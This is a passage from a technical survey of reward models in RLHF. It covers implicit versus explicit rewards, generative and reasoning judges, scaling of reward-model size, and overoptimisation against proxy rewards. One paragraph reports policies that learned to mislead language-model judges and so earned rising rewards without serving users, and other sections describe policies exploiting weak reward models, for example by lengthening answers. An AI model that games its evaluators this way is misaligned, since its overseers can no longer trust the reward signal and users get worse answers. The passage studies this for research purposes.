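For an implicit reward, with only the unembedding layer trained, the change is a sum over every pairing of a token in the new response with a token in a training response. Each pairing compares the hidden states before the two tokens and multiplies the result by a coefficient. For tokens from the chosen response, that coefficient is

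ρ = [1 if the tokens match, otherwise 0] − π(new token | training context) − π(training token | new context) + Σ_v π(v | new context) · π(v | training context)

Suppose the model gives "Yes" and "Sure" a probability of 0.5 each in both contexts, and the chosen response says "Yes". If a new response also says "Yes", ρ is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5, and training raises its reward. If it says "Sure", ρ is 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.5, and training lowers its reward, even though "Sure" means the same thing. This happens because the two probabilities sum to 1, so raising one lowers the other.

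Razin and colleagues also prove that in an extreme case, where responses are one token long and the hidden states are frozen, an implicit reward model stays at exactly 50% accuracy on tokens that were not in its training data, however long it trains. A reward head can rank the same tokens correctly if the hidden states are well organised.

The effect also appears when all the weights are trained. In a small experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the researchers wrote four agreeing responses (chosen) and four disagreeing ones (rejected). Both kinds of reward model learned these perfectly. On paraphrases of the eight responses, the reward heads were right every time, while the implicit models were right about 2% of the time. That is far worse than guessing, so training had reversed the implicit models' ranking of the paraphrases.

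The mathematics doesn't support a competing explanation, that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it must learn to solve problems, while a reward head only has to check solutions. The reasoning was that raising the reward of a correct answer means making the model more likely to write it. But an implicit reward model can score every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin δ while its total probability of producing a correct answer rises by a factor of no more than e^(δ/β). If δ equals β and that probability starts at one in a billion, the model can separate right from wrong perfectly and still have less than a three-in-a-billion chance of producing a right answer.

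Razin and colleagues confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. They are easy to check but hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter implicit reward model told valid cycles from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the 98.0% achieved with a reward head, but it could not generate any valid cycles.

The explanation based on wording is convincing where implicit rewards lose, but it does not explain why they won by 10 points on mathematics and code after training on chat. The paper does not explain that result either. It measures accuracy and trains no policies, though it does report that reward heads separate responses more widely relative to the overall spread of their scores. This should help a policy learn because it raises the reward variance.

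### From a one-token verdict to written reasoning

The simplest generative reward model outputs one token. The prompt contains the user's request, two responses labelled A and B, and a question about which is better. Training uses the usual next-token loss on the correct letter, and the probability of "A" is the predicted preference. The model can also judge a single response by answering "Yes" or "No" to a question about it. *RLBFF* (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model this way, with a stated principle in the prompt, so a developer can change what the model judges by editing that principle.

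The Yes-or-No version is closer to a reward head than it looks. If u_Yes and u_No are the rows of the unembedding matrix for the two tokens, then

log p(Yes) − log p(No) = (u_Yes − u_No) · h_last

which is a reward head with w = u_Yes − u_No. It starts from weights that already mean something, where an ordinary head starts from random ones, and the hidden state comes after an explicit question. It should therefore share the reward head's strengths, and Razin and colleagues found that their main conclusions about reward heads also held for a model that used the probability of "Yes" as its reward.

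A bigger change is to let the model reason in writing before giving its verdict. Preference datasets rarely contain reasoning to learn from, so Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write its own. The model produced several chains of reasoning for each pair, and the researchers sorted them by whether they ended in the right verdict. Fine-tuning on the successful chains alone barely helped, but applying DPO to both successful and unsuccessful chains worked much better.

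On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, the reasoning judge, the one-token judge and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model all scored 73% to 74%. But after training on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, code and logic, the models with explicit scores reached about 94% on held-out pairs and the reasoning judge 90.2%. On RewardBench's reasoning category, the reasoning judge scored 87.2%, the one-token judge 70.8%, and the Bradley–Terry model did worse than guessing. An untrained Llama asked to reason scored 76.6%, so only the reasoning judge's gains from training transferred to this benchmark. However, each of the reasoning judge's verdicts was a majority vote over 32 samples, and the voting accounted for as much as 4.9 points.

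The source of the reasoning also mattered. A judge trained on justifications that another model wrote for the known right answers did as well as the DPO version on held-out pairs but worse than the untrained Llama on RewardBench.

### Training the reasoning with reinforcement learning

Since 2025, researchers have mostly trained such judges by reinforcement learning, because a verdict on a labelled pair is easy to check. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek's version, in which the model first writes principles suited to the request, then a critique of each response, then a score from 1 to 10 for each. The reward used in GRPO training is 1 if the best response got the highest score and −1 otherwise. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar approach at Meta and reports that the judges learned to outline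 criteria, write their own reference answer for comparison, and re-check whether each response was correct.

DeepSeek also trained a Bradley–Terry model from the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, on all the training data it could use. It averaged 68.6% across four benchmarks, compared with 69.9% for the generative model. But the Bradley–Terry model was 6.9 points better at picking correct answers on one benchmark, and the generative model was 11.1 points better on another, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness.

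A generative reward model can use more computation to judge better because its written critiques vary from sample to sample. A scalar model can't, since its reward head returns the same score every time. Adding up the scores from 32 critiques raised the average to 71.0%. Using an ordinary scalar reward model to discard the worse half of the critiques before adding up the scores raised it to 72.8%.

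The starting model has to be able to reason. *HelpSteer3-Preference* tried this kind of training on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct without success, then switched to a related model that had already learned to reason.

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the cleanest measure of how much reasoning adds to accuracy, because it tests a single Qwen3 8B model with and without reasoning. The model averaged 77.6% on three benchmarks when its first token was the verdict and 84.2% when it reasoned first. Letting it reason only when the first token was uncertain kept the full accuracy with 22.5% fewer tokens. However, an ordinary Skywork reward model built on the same Qwen3 8B averaged 83.2%. According to the paper, the Skywork model was trained on 20 million annotated examples and the reasoning model on 20,000. Reasoning seems to replace a great deal of preference data, which matters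 less to a developer who already has the data.

### The cost during policy training

An ordinary reward model reads each response once, while a reasoning judge also writes hundreds of tokens, one at a time. *RLBFF* puts the difference at about two orders of magnitude. This limited the study to training one reasoning judge, using the data mixture that had worked best for its one-token models.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that their most thorough judge generated an average of 982 tokens per verdict. They trained each policy on 32 GPUs and used another 32 to run the judge. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or some 7,700 GPU-hours. Judges that compare responses in pairs need even more compute, since a GRPO group of eight contains 28 pairs. Training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long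 on the same hardware.

### Does the extra accuracy reach the policy?

Few studies directly compare scalar and generative rewards in policy training. The most useful is *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which trained both kinds of reward model on the 40,500 preference labels of HelpSteer3 and used each to train Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO. The generative model compared each response with a reference response from the same policy, and the reward was the probability it assigned to the new response being better. The table shows results with 8-billion-parameter reward models and a policy that reasons before it answers. Other language models grade the first three tests.

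| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| Reward head | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Probability of the verdict, after reasoning | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Probability of the verdict, no reasoning | 35.1 | 8.0 | 50.1 | 43.6 |
| Wins against the rest of the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Wins against fixed anchor responses | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 47.8 |

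The generative models were clearly more accurate than the reward head at ranking pairs, but using their verdict probabilities as rewards produced policies that were hardly better. On two tests, the version with reasoning was slightly worse. One reason is that once a model has written out its reasoning, its verdict probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so if all eight responses in a group beat the reference, their rewards barely differ.

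Counting wins avoids this. When eight responses are compared with one another, each response's reward is its number of wins, from 0 to 7, which distinguishes a clear winner from a narrow one. Comparing responses with anchors from a fixed policy also makes this distinction, and it takes fewer comparisons if there are only a few anchors.

These gains are large, but they can't all be credited to written verdicts. The generative model was also trained on the annotators' written explanations, and the reward head wasn't. Nobody tried ranking the reward head's scores in the same way, so some of the improvement may come from using ranks.

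In a much narrower task, judging the relevance of search results in an online shop, *SHE* (2025) found almost no difference between scalar and generative rewards. The scalar reward raised the policy's F1 score by 0.27 points and the generative one by 0.62.

### Answer-only and reasoning judges for creative writing

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared the two generative formats over a range of sizes on creative writing, where no program can check the result. They used pairs of Reddit stories written for the same prompt and counted the story with more votes as better. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 of these pairs to serve as the gold judge. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

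The gold judge then relabelled about 21,800 pairs of stories, and the team trained smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on these labels. They used supervised fine-tuning to train answer-only judges to output A or B, and GRPO with a reward for the right verdict to train reasoning judges. At every size, the reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on held-out stories more often than the answer-only judge did.

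The team then used each judge to train a policy by online DPO. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the team dropped the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out. Every ten steps the team saved a sample of the policy's stories, and the gold judge compared the samples to produce Elo ratings. These are Bradley–Terry scores on the chess scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The table shows the best rating with an answer-only judge minus the best with a reasoning judge.

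| Policy | Judge | Lead of answer-only, in Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The less accurate format produced the better policy in seven of eight settings. The average lead was 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. Five of the eight intervals exclude zero, but the intervals reflect only the sampling of comparisons. They don't measure variation between training runs, because each setting had only one run per format.

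Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more points between their peak and the end of training, 130 on average against 60 with answer-only judges. In the run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, the reasoning judge's rating of the policy kept rising from step 320 to step 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. This was below the 542 of a policy trained with an off-the-shelf reasoning judge, which had not been trained on the preference data.

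Even within a single format, a more accurate judge did not always train a better policy. The team saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version from step 250, which was 79.2% accurate, trained a better policy than the version from step 300, which was 82.3% accurate.

### Larger judges than the policy

Judge size had a clearer effect. With the policy fixed at 4 billion parameters, answer-only judges larger than the policy improved it more than one of the same size. The average gold rating of the five best snapshots was 1467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1513 with 8 billion and 1630 with 14 billion. Reasoning judges also tended to help more as they grew, but the 8-billion-parameter one (1488) did better than the 14-billion-parameter one (1437).

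Raychev and colleagues fitted a formula to all 16 runs. With answer-only judges, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 points, and doubling the policy's size with a gain of 176. With reasoning judges, the gains were 116 and 119. Because the formula has six coefficients and was fitted to only 16 runs, these figures describe this experiment and can't safely predict the results of another. With 12 billion parameters in total, an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter judge beat the reverse arrangement when the judges gave only answers, but lost to it when they reasoned.

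### How far to trust the gold judge

All these ratings come from an answer-only Qwen3 judge trained by supervised fine-tuning. The answer-only judges resemble it more than the reasoning judges do, so they may share preferences with it that have little to do with good writing. The two formats also had different training objectives, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning itself caused the harm.

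The team checked the result with a second judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, on 80 pairs of stories from two of the settings. It chose the answer-only policy's story in 42 pairs, or 52.5%, with an interval of 41.7% to 63.1%. The team calls this inconclusive, which is fair on the question of which format is better. The result casts more doubt on the size of the effect, because the gold judge's ratings imply that answer-only should win about 69% and 82% of comparisons in those two settings, or about 60 of the 80.

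High gold ratings also coincided with less varied outputs. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy opened with the same line.

### A study with the opposite result

Liu, Yu and colleagues had found earlier in 2026 that reasoning judges were much better for training policies. Their gold judge was OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, and their smaller judges were again Qwen3 models. Every policy trained with score-only judges overoptimised. Larger judges delayed this, and neither a KL penalty nor written criteria from the gold judge prevented it. With reasoning judges, the gold reward kept rising until the end of training. Accuracy again did not predict the outcome. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge produced a better-rated policy than a 14-billion-parameter score-only judge did, even though the score-only judge agreed with the gold judge slightly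 more often.

When the researchers read the winning policies' outputs, however, they found that the policies had learned to mislead language-model judges. Their outputs earned rising rewards from the gold judge, and higher ratings from a different judge on a public benchmark, without answering users well.

The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. The successful reasoning judges of Liu, Yu and colleagues had first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. When the researchers skipped that step and used only reinforcement learning, as Raychev and colleagues did, the policies overoptimised just as they had with score-only judges. In both studies, the best judges were those whose training most resembled the gold judge's. They could have learned its standards better, or their policies could have exploited weaknesses the gold judge shared. Only human readers or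 an unrelated judge could distinguish these explanations.

Neither study included a reward head. The answer-only judges are similar to one, since their verdict also comes from a linear function of one hidden state, but Raychev and colleagues gave theirs both stories together, whereas an ordinary reward model scores each story separately.

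## Does a larger reward model train a better policy?

A larger reward model could rank held-out pairs more accurately, withstand more optimisation before the gold reward starts to fall, or produce a better final policy. Raychev and colleagues found that larger generative judges mostly trained better policies, even when the judges were larger than the policy. For reward models with a reward head, the evidence that size helps is strongest for accuracy and weakest for the final policy.

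### Accuracy rises with size

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Accuracy rose by about 1.8 points with each doubling of model size and about 1.1 points with each doubling of the data. At those rates, doubling the model size improves accuracy about as much as tripling the number of labels. With all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter model came close to the accuracy of a single human labeller, so a much larger model could improve little on that task.

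They also compared two of their reward models on harder tests. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each model agreed with the labellers or picked the better summary.

| Test | 1.3B | 6.7B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of news articles, after training only on Reddit posts | 62.4 | 66.5 | 66.9 |
| A summary against the same summary with a small improvement | 79.4 | 82.8 | 84.1 |
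| A summary against a copy that swaps who did what | 92.9 | 97.2 | – |

The larger model made less than half as many mistakes as the smaller one about who did what, but it was still biased towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the larger model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar trend in 2022. Across reward models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of model size and of dataset size.

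The trend also holds for newer models. For Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues trained reward models from four Qwen2.5 chat models on the same 82,000 pairs. The versions with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters scored 92.0%, 93.2%, 93.6% and 95.2% on RewardBench. The gain averages only about 0.9 points per doubling in size, but scores this high leave little room for improvement, and the largest model made 40% fewer errors than the smallest. The smaller models' rewards also depended more on a response's style and less on its overall quality.

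A larger reward model can need more training data than is available. *SoliReward* (2025), which trained reward models for generated video, found large gains from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, mostly on kinds of video outside the training data. Going from 8 billion to 14 billion added little, and on unfamiliar videos it narrowed the gap between the scores of good and bad examples, which suggests that the largest model had overfitted.

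### Better data can outweigh size

The 8-billion-parameter Llama model in Skywork's second series (2025) scores 84.1% on RewardBench 2, while scalar reward models with 70 billion parameters score about 76%. The main difference is the data. Skywork collected about 40 million preference pairs and trained on a filtered subset of 26 million. People checked the labels on a small part of the pool, and language models labelled similar pairs using those verified examples as a guide. Reward models trained on the verified data then filtered the rest, keeping pairs whose labels agreed with their scores.

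Size still made a difference within the series in Fein and colleagues' tests on mathematics solutions, where the Qwen3 version with 8 billion parameters was more accurate than the one with 0.6 billion.

The amount of preference data alone doesn't explain Skywork's result. Wang and colleagues also trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model starting from WorldPM, which had already trained on 15 million preference pairs, mostly from forum votes. This reward model learned faster at first but finished at 94.1% on RewardBench, one point below the one that started from the ordinary Qwen2.5 chat model.

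The choice of starting model can also matter more than its size. With Qwen3's reasoning mode off, a reward model built on Qwen3 14B scored 91.7%, slightly less than the one built on Qwen2.5 7B. With the mode on, it scored 46.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing on pairs. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen3's training had concentrated on mathematics and code at the expense of general preferences.

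### Measuring overoptimisation with a gold model

Measuring how much a policy can be optimised against a reward model before it gets worse takes far more labels than people can cheaply provide, because they have to judge the policy again at every stage. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, using it as the gold model and treating its scores as the truth.

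The experiment had four steps:

1. A policy fine-tuned on InstructGPT's demonstrations wrote pairs of responses.
2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the response it scored higher as preferred. The researchers kept 10% for testing.
3. Proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters trained on the other 90,000.
4. The researchers optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, with best-of-N or PPO, and recorded the gold score along the way.

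They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-N, this follows directly from the number of samples:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

When the policy's output is the best of n responses, a formula gives the KL from n alone: 5.9 for 1,000 responses and 10.0 for 60,000. PPO has no such formula, so its KL was measured during training. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty, which let the policy move far enough for the gold score to fall.

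### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found simple formulas for the gold reward in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. The initial policy has a gold reward of zero. For best-of-N the formula is

R(d) = d (α − β d)

and for reinforcement learning it is

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are fitted separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. In both formulas, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation reduces it.

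The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is where log d = α/β − 1. Substituting these values into the formulas gives the height of each peak.

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α / (2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α² / (4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
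| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | α / β | e^(α/β) |

The gain disappears at twice the distance at which it peaks (four times the KL) with best-of-N, and at 2.7 times that distance (7.4 times the KL) with reinforcement learning. A developer who stops somewhat late therefore loses only part of the gain.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and its predictions held when they tested it with up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right at the very start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

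### What a larger reward model changes in the curves

For both methods, β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every size, so a larger proxy helped only by lowering β. For best-of-N, α also changed with size.

A small change in β can have a large effect, as an example with invented coefficients shows. With α = 0.45 and β = 0.15 for reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at a KL of 55, with a height of 1.11 standard deviations of the gold model's scores. If a larger reward model lowers β by a sixth, to 0.125, the peak moves to a KL of 181 and its height rises to 1.68. For best-of-N with α = 0.6, lowering β from 0.12 to 0.10 moves the peak from about 1,400 samples to 22,000, but raises its height only from 0.75 to 0.90.

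A KL penalty doesn't have the same effect as a larger reward model. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold reward at a given KL divergence stayed the same, so the penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds, a penalty can keep a policy from passing the peak, but only a better reward model can raise it.

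Gao and colleagues suggest a reason why size works through β. Suppose a proxy score is the true score plus random noise, and both follow bell curves. Selecting high proxy scores then selects partly for noise, and the expected gain in true score is the gain in proxy score multiplied by

variance of true score / (variance of true score + variance of noise)

If the noise has a quarter of the true score's variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings 0.8 points of gold reward. This noise makes gains smaller but cannot make the gold reward fall, so the fall must have another cause. They think it is mostly that the policy starts producing responses unlike any the proxy was trained on. If they are right, a larger reward model has a lower β because its judgments generalise better to unfamiliar text.

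### How data and policy size affect the curves

More training data also raised the gold reward, though the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that point, larger proxies generally improved faster. Four times as much new data helped substantially, but repeating the same data four times had no effect.

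Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxy reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever combination of model size and data produced that loss. They found weak evidence for this. If it is true, a developer can make a reward model more robust by adding either parameters or labels, and a small model trained on excellent data should withstand optimisation as well as a large one with the same loss.

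"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compares policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, optimized against the same proxy. The larger policy gained less from training because it started from a higher gold score. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, which suggests that it didn't find the proxy's weaknesses sooner. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same for both policies. The results were similar whether the proxy had 12 million or 3 billion parameters.

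The formula for reinforcement learning also predicts how much a developer gains by collecting new labels during training and retraining the reward model. If the policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, and the coefficients stay the same, the total gold reward is

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d (α − β log d) + β d log k

The extra term is proportional to β, which is larger for smaller reward models, so retraining should help most when the reward model is small. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction, and it must fail for very large k, because the formula doesn't hold at short distances.

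### What later work has confirmed and revised

The rise and fall of the gold reward has appeared in many settings. In earlier work, Stiennon and colleagues optimised policies increasingly hard against an early reward model, and human labellers liked the summaries more at first and then less. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cites 2024 work by Rafael Rafailov and colleagues that found the same pattern in DPO.

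The effect of size has been tested less. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the largest proxy was half the size of the 6-billion-parameter gold model, and both were GPT-3 models. Their results show that larger proxies are better at imitating a gold model whose labels contain no noise. The experiment treated the gold model's judgments as correct even when they were wrong, so it can't show whether larger reward models are less prone to learn the mistakes in human labels.

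*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* fills the gap that Gao and colleagues left on data. Its theory treats the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true reward is at most

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all responses that are suitable answers to a given prompt. The first limit is the familiar square root of KL. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of many draws from a bell curve rises only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

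This limit grows very slowly, since √log M rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The theory also implies that a developer should raise the allowed KL divergence in step with log M, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in data.

The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. With noiseless labels, a curve based on √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward at every proxy size. The paper used best-of-N and also reweighted sampled responses to imitate the ideal policy under a KL penalty. It trained no policies, so it doesn't show whether the same law holds in PPO.

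The limit applies however the developer fits the reward model, so in this theory a larger model can approach it but not exceed it. The limit is less strict for real reward models, because the theory assumes no information about a response before the comparisons, and pretraining already provides a great deal.

Gao and colleagues' result on policy size may not hold for every kind of reward. Raychev and colleagues trained two policies against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The 8-billion-parameter policy reached its best gold rating after about 130 steps, and the 4-billion-parameter policy after about 320. The two results don't directly conflict, because a larger policy might reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps.

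### InstructGPT's single reward model

Ouyang and colleagues used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, partly because training a 175-billion-parameter one was unstable. The larger reward model could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but using it with a value function of the same size would have greatly increased the compute needed for PPO. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models "led to equally strong PPO models". Ouyang and colleagues published no figures for this comparison, so a modest difference remains possible.

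InstructGPT shows that a reward model can improve a policy 29 times its size. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO to the SFT model of the same size.

### Larger reward models at Zhipu

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained a 9-billion-parameter GLM-4 policy against reward models of 9 billion and 32 billion parameters, both trained on the same data. The table shows the average score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge. The SFT model scored 50.7.

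| Algorithm and responses per prompt | 9B reward model | 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, 4 | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| GRPO, 4 | 52.0 | 53.6 |
| PPO, 16 | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| GRPO, 16 | 53.1 | 53.9 |

The larger reward model produced a better policy every time, by 0.6 to 1.6 points. With the smaller reward model, sampling 16 responses per prompt instead of 4 brought a similar gain of 0.7 to 1.1 points. The improvement from PPO was also well below the improvement from best-of-N with the same reward models, so the policy gained only part of the benefit of the larger reward model.

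On AlignBench, a test of general helpfulness in Chinese, the smaller reward model trained the better policy. Hou and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the larger one had overfitted the noise in the preference labels. This would explain why size helped on reasoning but not on helpfulness, because their reward models learned mathematics and code from labels of correct and incorrect, which are much less noisy than preferences.

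They also varied the policy's size. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. Gains also shrank as the policy grew when the reward model had 200 billion parameters, so a reward model too small to teach the largest policy can't be the whole explanation. Larger policies start with higher scores and have less left to gain, as Gao and colleagues had found.

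### Nvidia's comparison from 7 to 72 billion parameters

Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy, AceReason-Nemotron, with each of their four Qwen2.5 reward models, using the same recipe each time. The largest reward model produced the policy with the best results on ArenaHard with style control, which adjusts for length and formatting. That policy also scored about 3 points higher on AIME25, a mathematics competition, than the one trained with the smallest reward model, although the RLHF prompts contained no mathematics. On code, the choice of reward model changed scores by less than a point.

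The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model scored much higher on ArenaHard without style control than with it, because it had raised its reward partly by writing longer answers. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, response length stayed far more stable. As Gao and colleagues' curves predict, the smaller reward model was easier for the policy to exploit.

The comparison may exaggerate the effect of size, however. The shared recipe had no KL penalty, which suits a large reward model better than a small one. In separate experiments with the 7-billion-parameter reward model, Wang and colleagues tried three ways to keep training stable:

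- They added a small KL penalty.
- They averaged the loss within each response before averaging across responses, so that long responses no longer counted for more.
- They normalised the rewards within each group and passed them through the tanh function, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1. A response scoring three standard deviations above the mean then gets 0.995, only slightly more than the 0.964 for two.

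Using all three measures instead of the KL penalty alone moved the best checkpoint before training collapsed from step 350 to step 950 and raised its ArenaHard score from 46.6 to 50.8. Under style control the gain was smaller, from 43.1 to 45.8. Training with the 72-billion-parameter reward model was stable without these measures, and the results were about as good as with them or slightly better. A developer with a small reward model can therefore recover some of the difference through careful training, though nobody has measured how much would remain.

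### Newer comparisons

Two studies from 2026 also found that larger reward models trained better policies. *CodeScaler* (2026) trained reward models for code with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The resulting policies averaged 35.4, 37.2 and 38.6 on coding benchmarks. *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) used Qwen2.5 chat models as the reward model for a 7-billion-parameter policy that learns when to use image tools. On V*, a test of finding small details in pictures, the policy scored 69.1 before training, and then as follows:

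| Reward model | Policy's score on V* | Gain over the next smaller reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 80.1 | – |
| 14B | 85.9 | 5.8 |
| 32B | 88.0 | 2.1 |
| 72B | 90.1 | 2.1 |

Even the smallest reward model produced most of the improvement that the largest one did.

*CodeScaler* also shows that a reward model's training data matters a lot. Policies averaged 29.3 when trained with a general-purpose 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and 33.2 with an earlier 7-billion-parameter reward model for code. The policy trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter CodeScaler model scored higher than both. A developer with a specific task may gain more from suitable training pairs than from four times as many parameters.

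A larger reward model doesn't always train a better policy, even when the training data is the same. Shang and colleagues found that Skywork's 1-billion-parameter Llama reward model improved all four policies more than its 8-billion-parameter one, while its two Qwen3 reward models performed about equally. All of these policies had 3 billion parameters or fewer, so a small reward model may have been enough to score their responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that the best reward model also varies with the policy, for reasons the next section explains.

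### What a larger reward model costs

A larger reward model makes PPO take more compute, mostly because the value function grows with it. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), as in OpenAI's work, the value function is initialized from the reward model, so the two are the same size. PPO only runs the reward model on text, but it also has to train the value function.

Training a model takes about eight times as much memory per weight as keeping it frozen: 16 bytes compared with 2. Ouyang and colleagues stored each weight as a 16-bit number (2 bytes) and kept a 32-bit master copy (4 bytes). Adam's two running averages add 8 bytes, and a 16-bit gradient adds 2. The table applies these figures to five set-ups, in gigabytes, excluding the memory for intermediate results.

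| Set-up | Policy | Reference | Reward model | Value function | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 175B policy, 6B reward model | 2,800 | 350 | 12 | 96 | 3,258 |
| PPO, 175B policy, 175B reward model | 2,800 | 350 | 350 | 2,800 | 6,300 |
| PPO, 7B policy, 7B reward model | 112 | 14 | 14 | 112 | 252 |
| PPO, 7B policy, 72B reward model | 112 | 14 | 144 | 1,152 | 1,422 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty, 7B policy, 72B reward model | 112 | – | 144 | – | 256 |

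A reward model as large as InstructGPT's largest policy would have nearly doubled the memory PPO needed. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, moving from a 7-billion to a 72-billion-parameter reward model multiplies PPO's memory by more than five. GRPO has no value function, and without a KL penalty it needs no reference model, so Wang and colleagues' set-up (last row) takes about as much memory as PPO with a reward model a tenth of the size. A developer who prefers PPO can initialize the value function from a smaller reward model, which would cut the fourth row's total to 382 gigabytes.

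The larger reward model also takes more computation. A transformer performs about two operations per weight for each token it reads or writes, and about six for each token it trains on. A 7-billion-parameter policy therefore needs about 56 billion operations per token to write a response and learn from it. Reading the response takes a 7-billion-parameter reward model another 14 billion operations per token, for a total of about 70 billion. A 72-billion-parameter reward model takes 144 billion, which brings the total to about 200 billion.

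The actual increase is often much smaller. Wang and colleagues' policies reason at length before they answer, and the reward model reads only the answer. If the answer makes up an eighth of the tokens, the total rises 28%, from about 58 billion to 74 billion operations per token. Scoring also takes less time per operation than generation does, because the reward model can read all the tokens of an answer at once, while the policy must write them one by one.

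Nvidia has since moved to a still larger reward model that lacks this advantage. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes RLHF with a generative reward model built on a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which writes out its reasoning and compares every pair of responses to a prompt. At 2 bytes per weight, it takes up 470 gigabytes. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 22 billion of its weights per token. Each token therefore takes less computation than with the earlier 72-billion-parameter model, but the new model has to generate many more tokens.

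## Why can a more accurate reward model train a worse policy?

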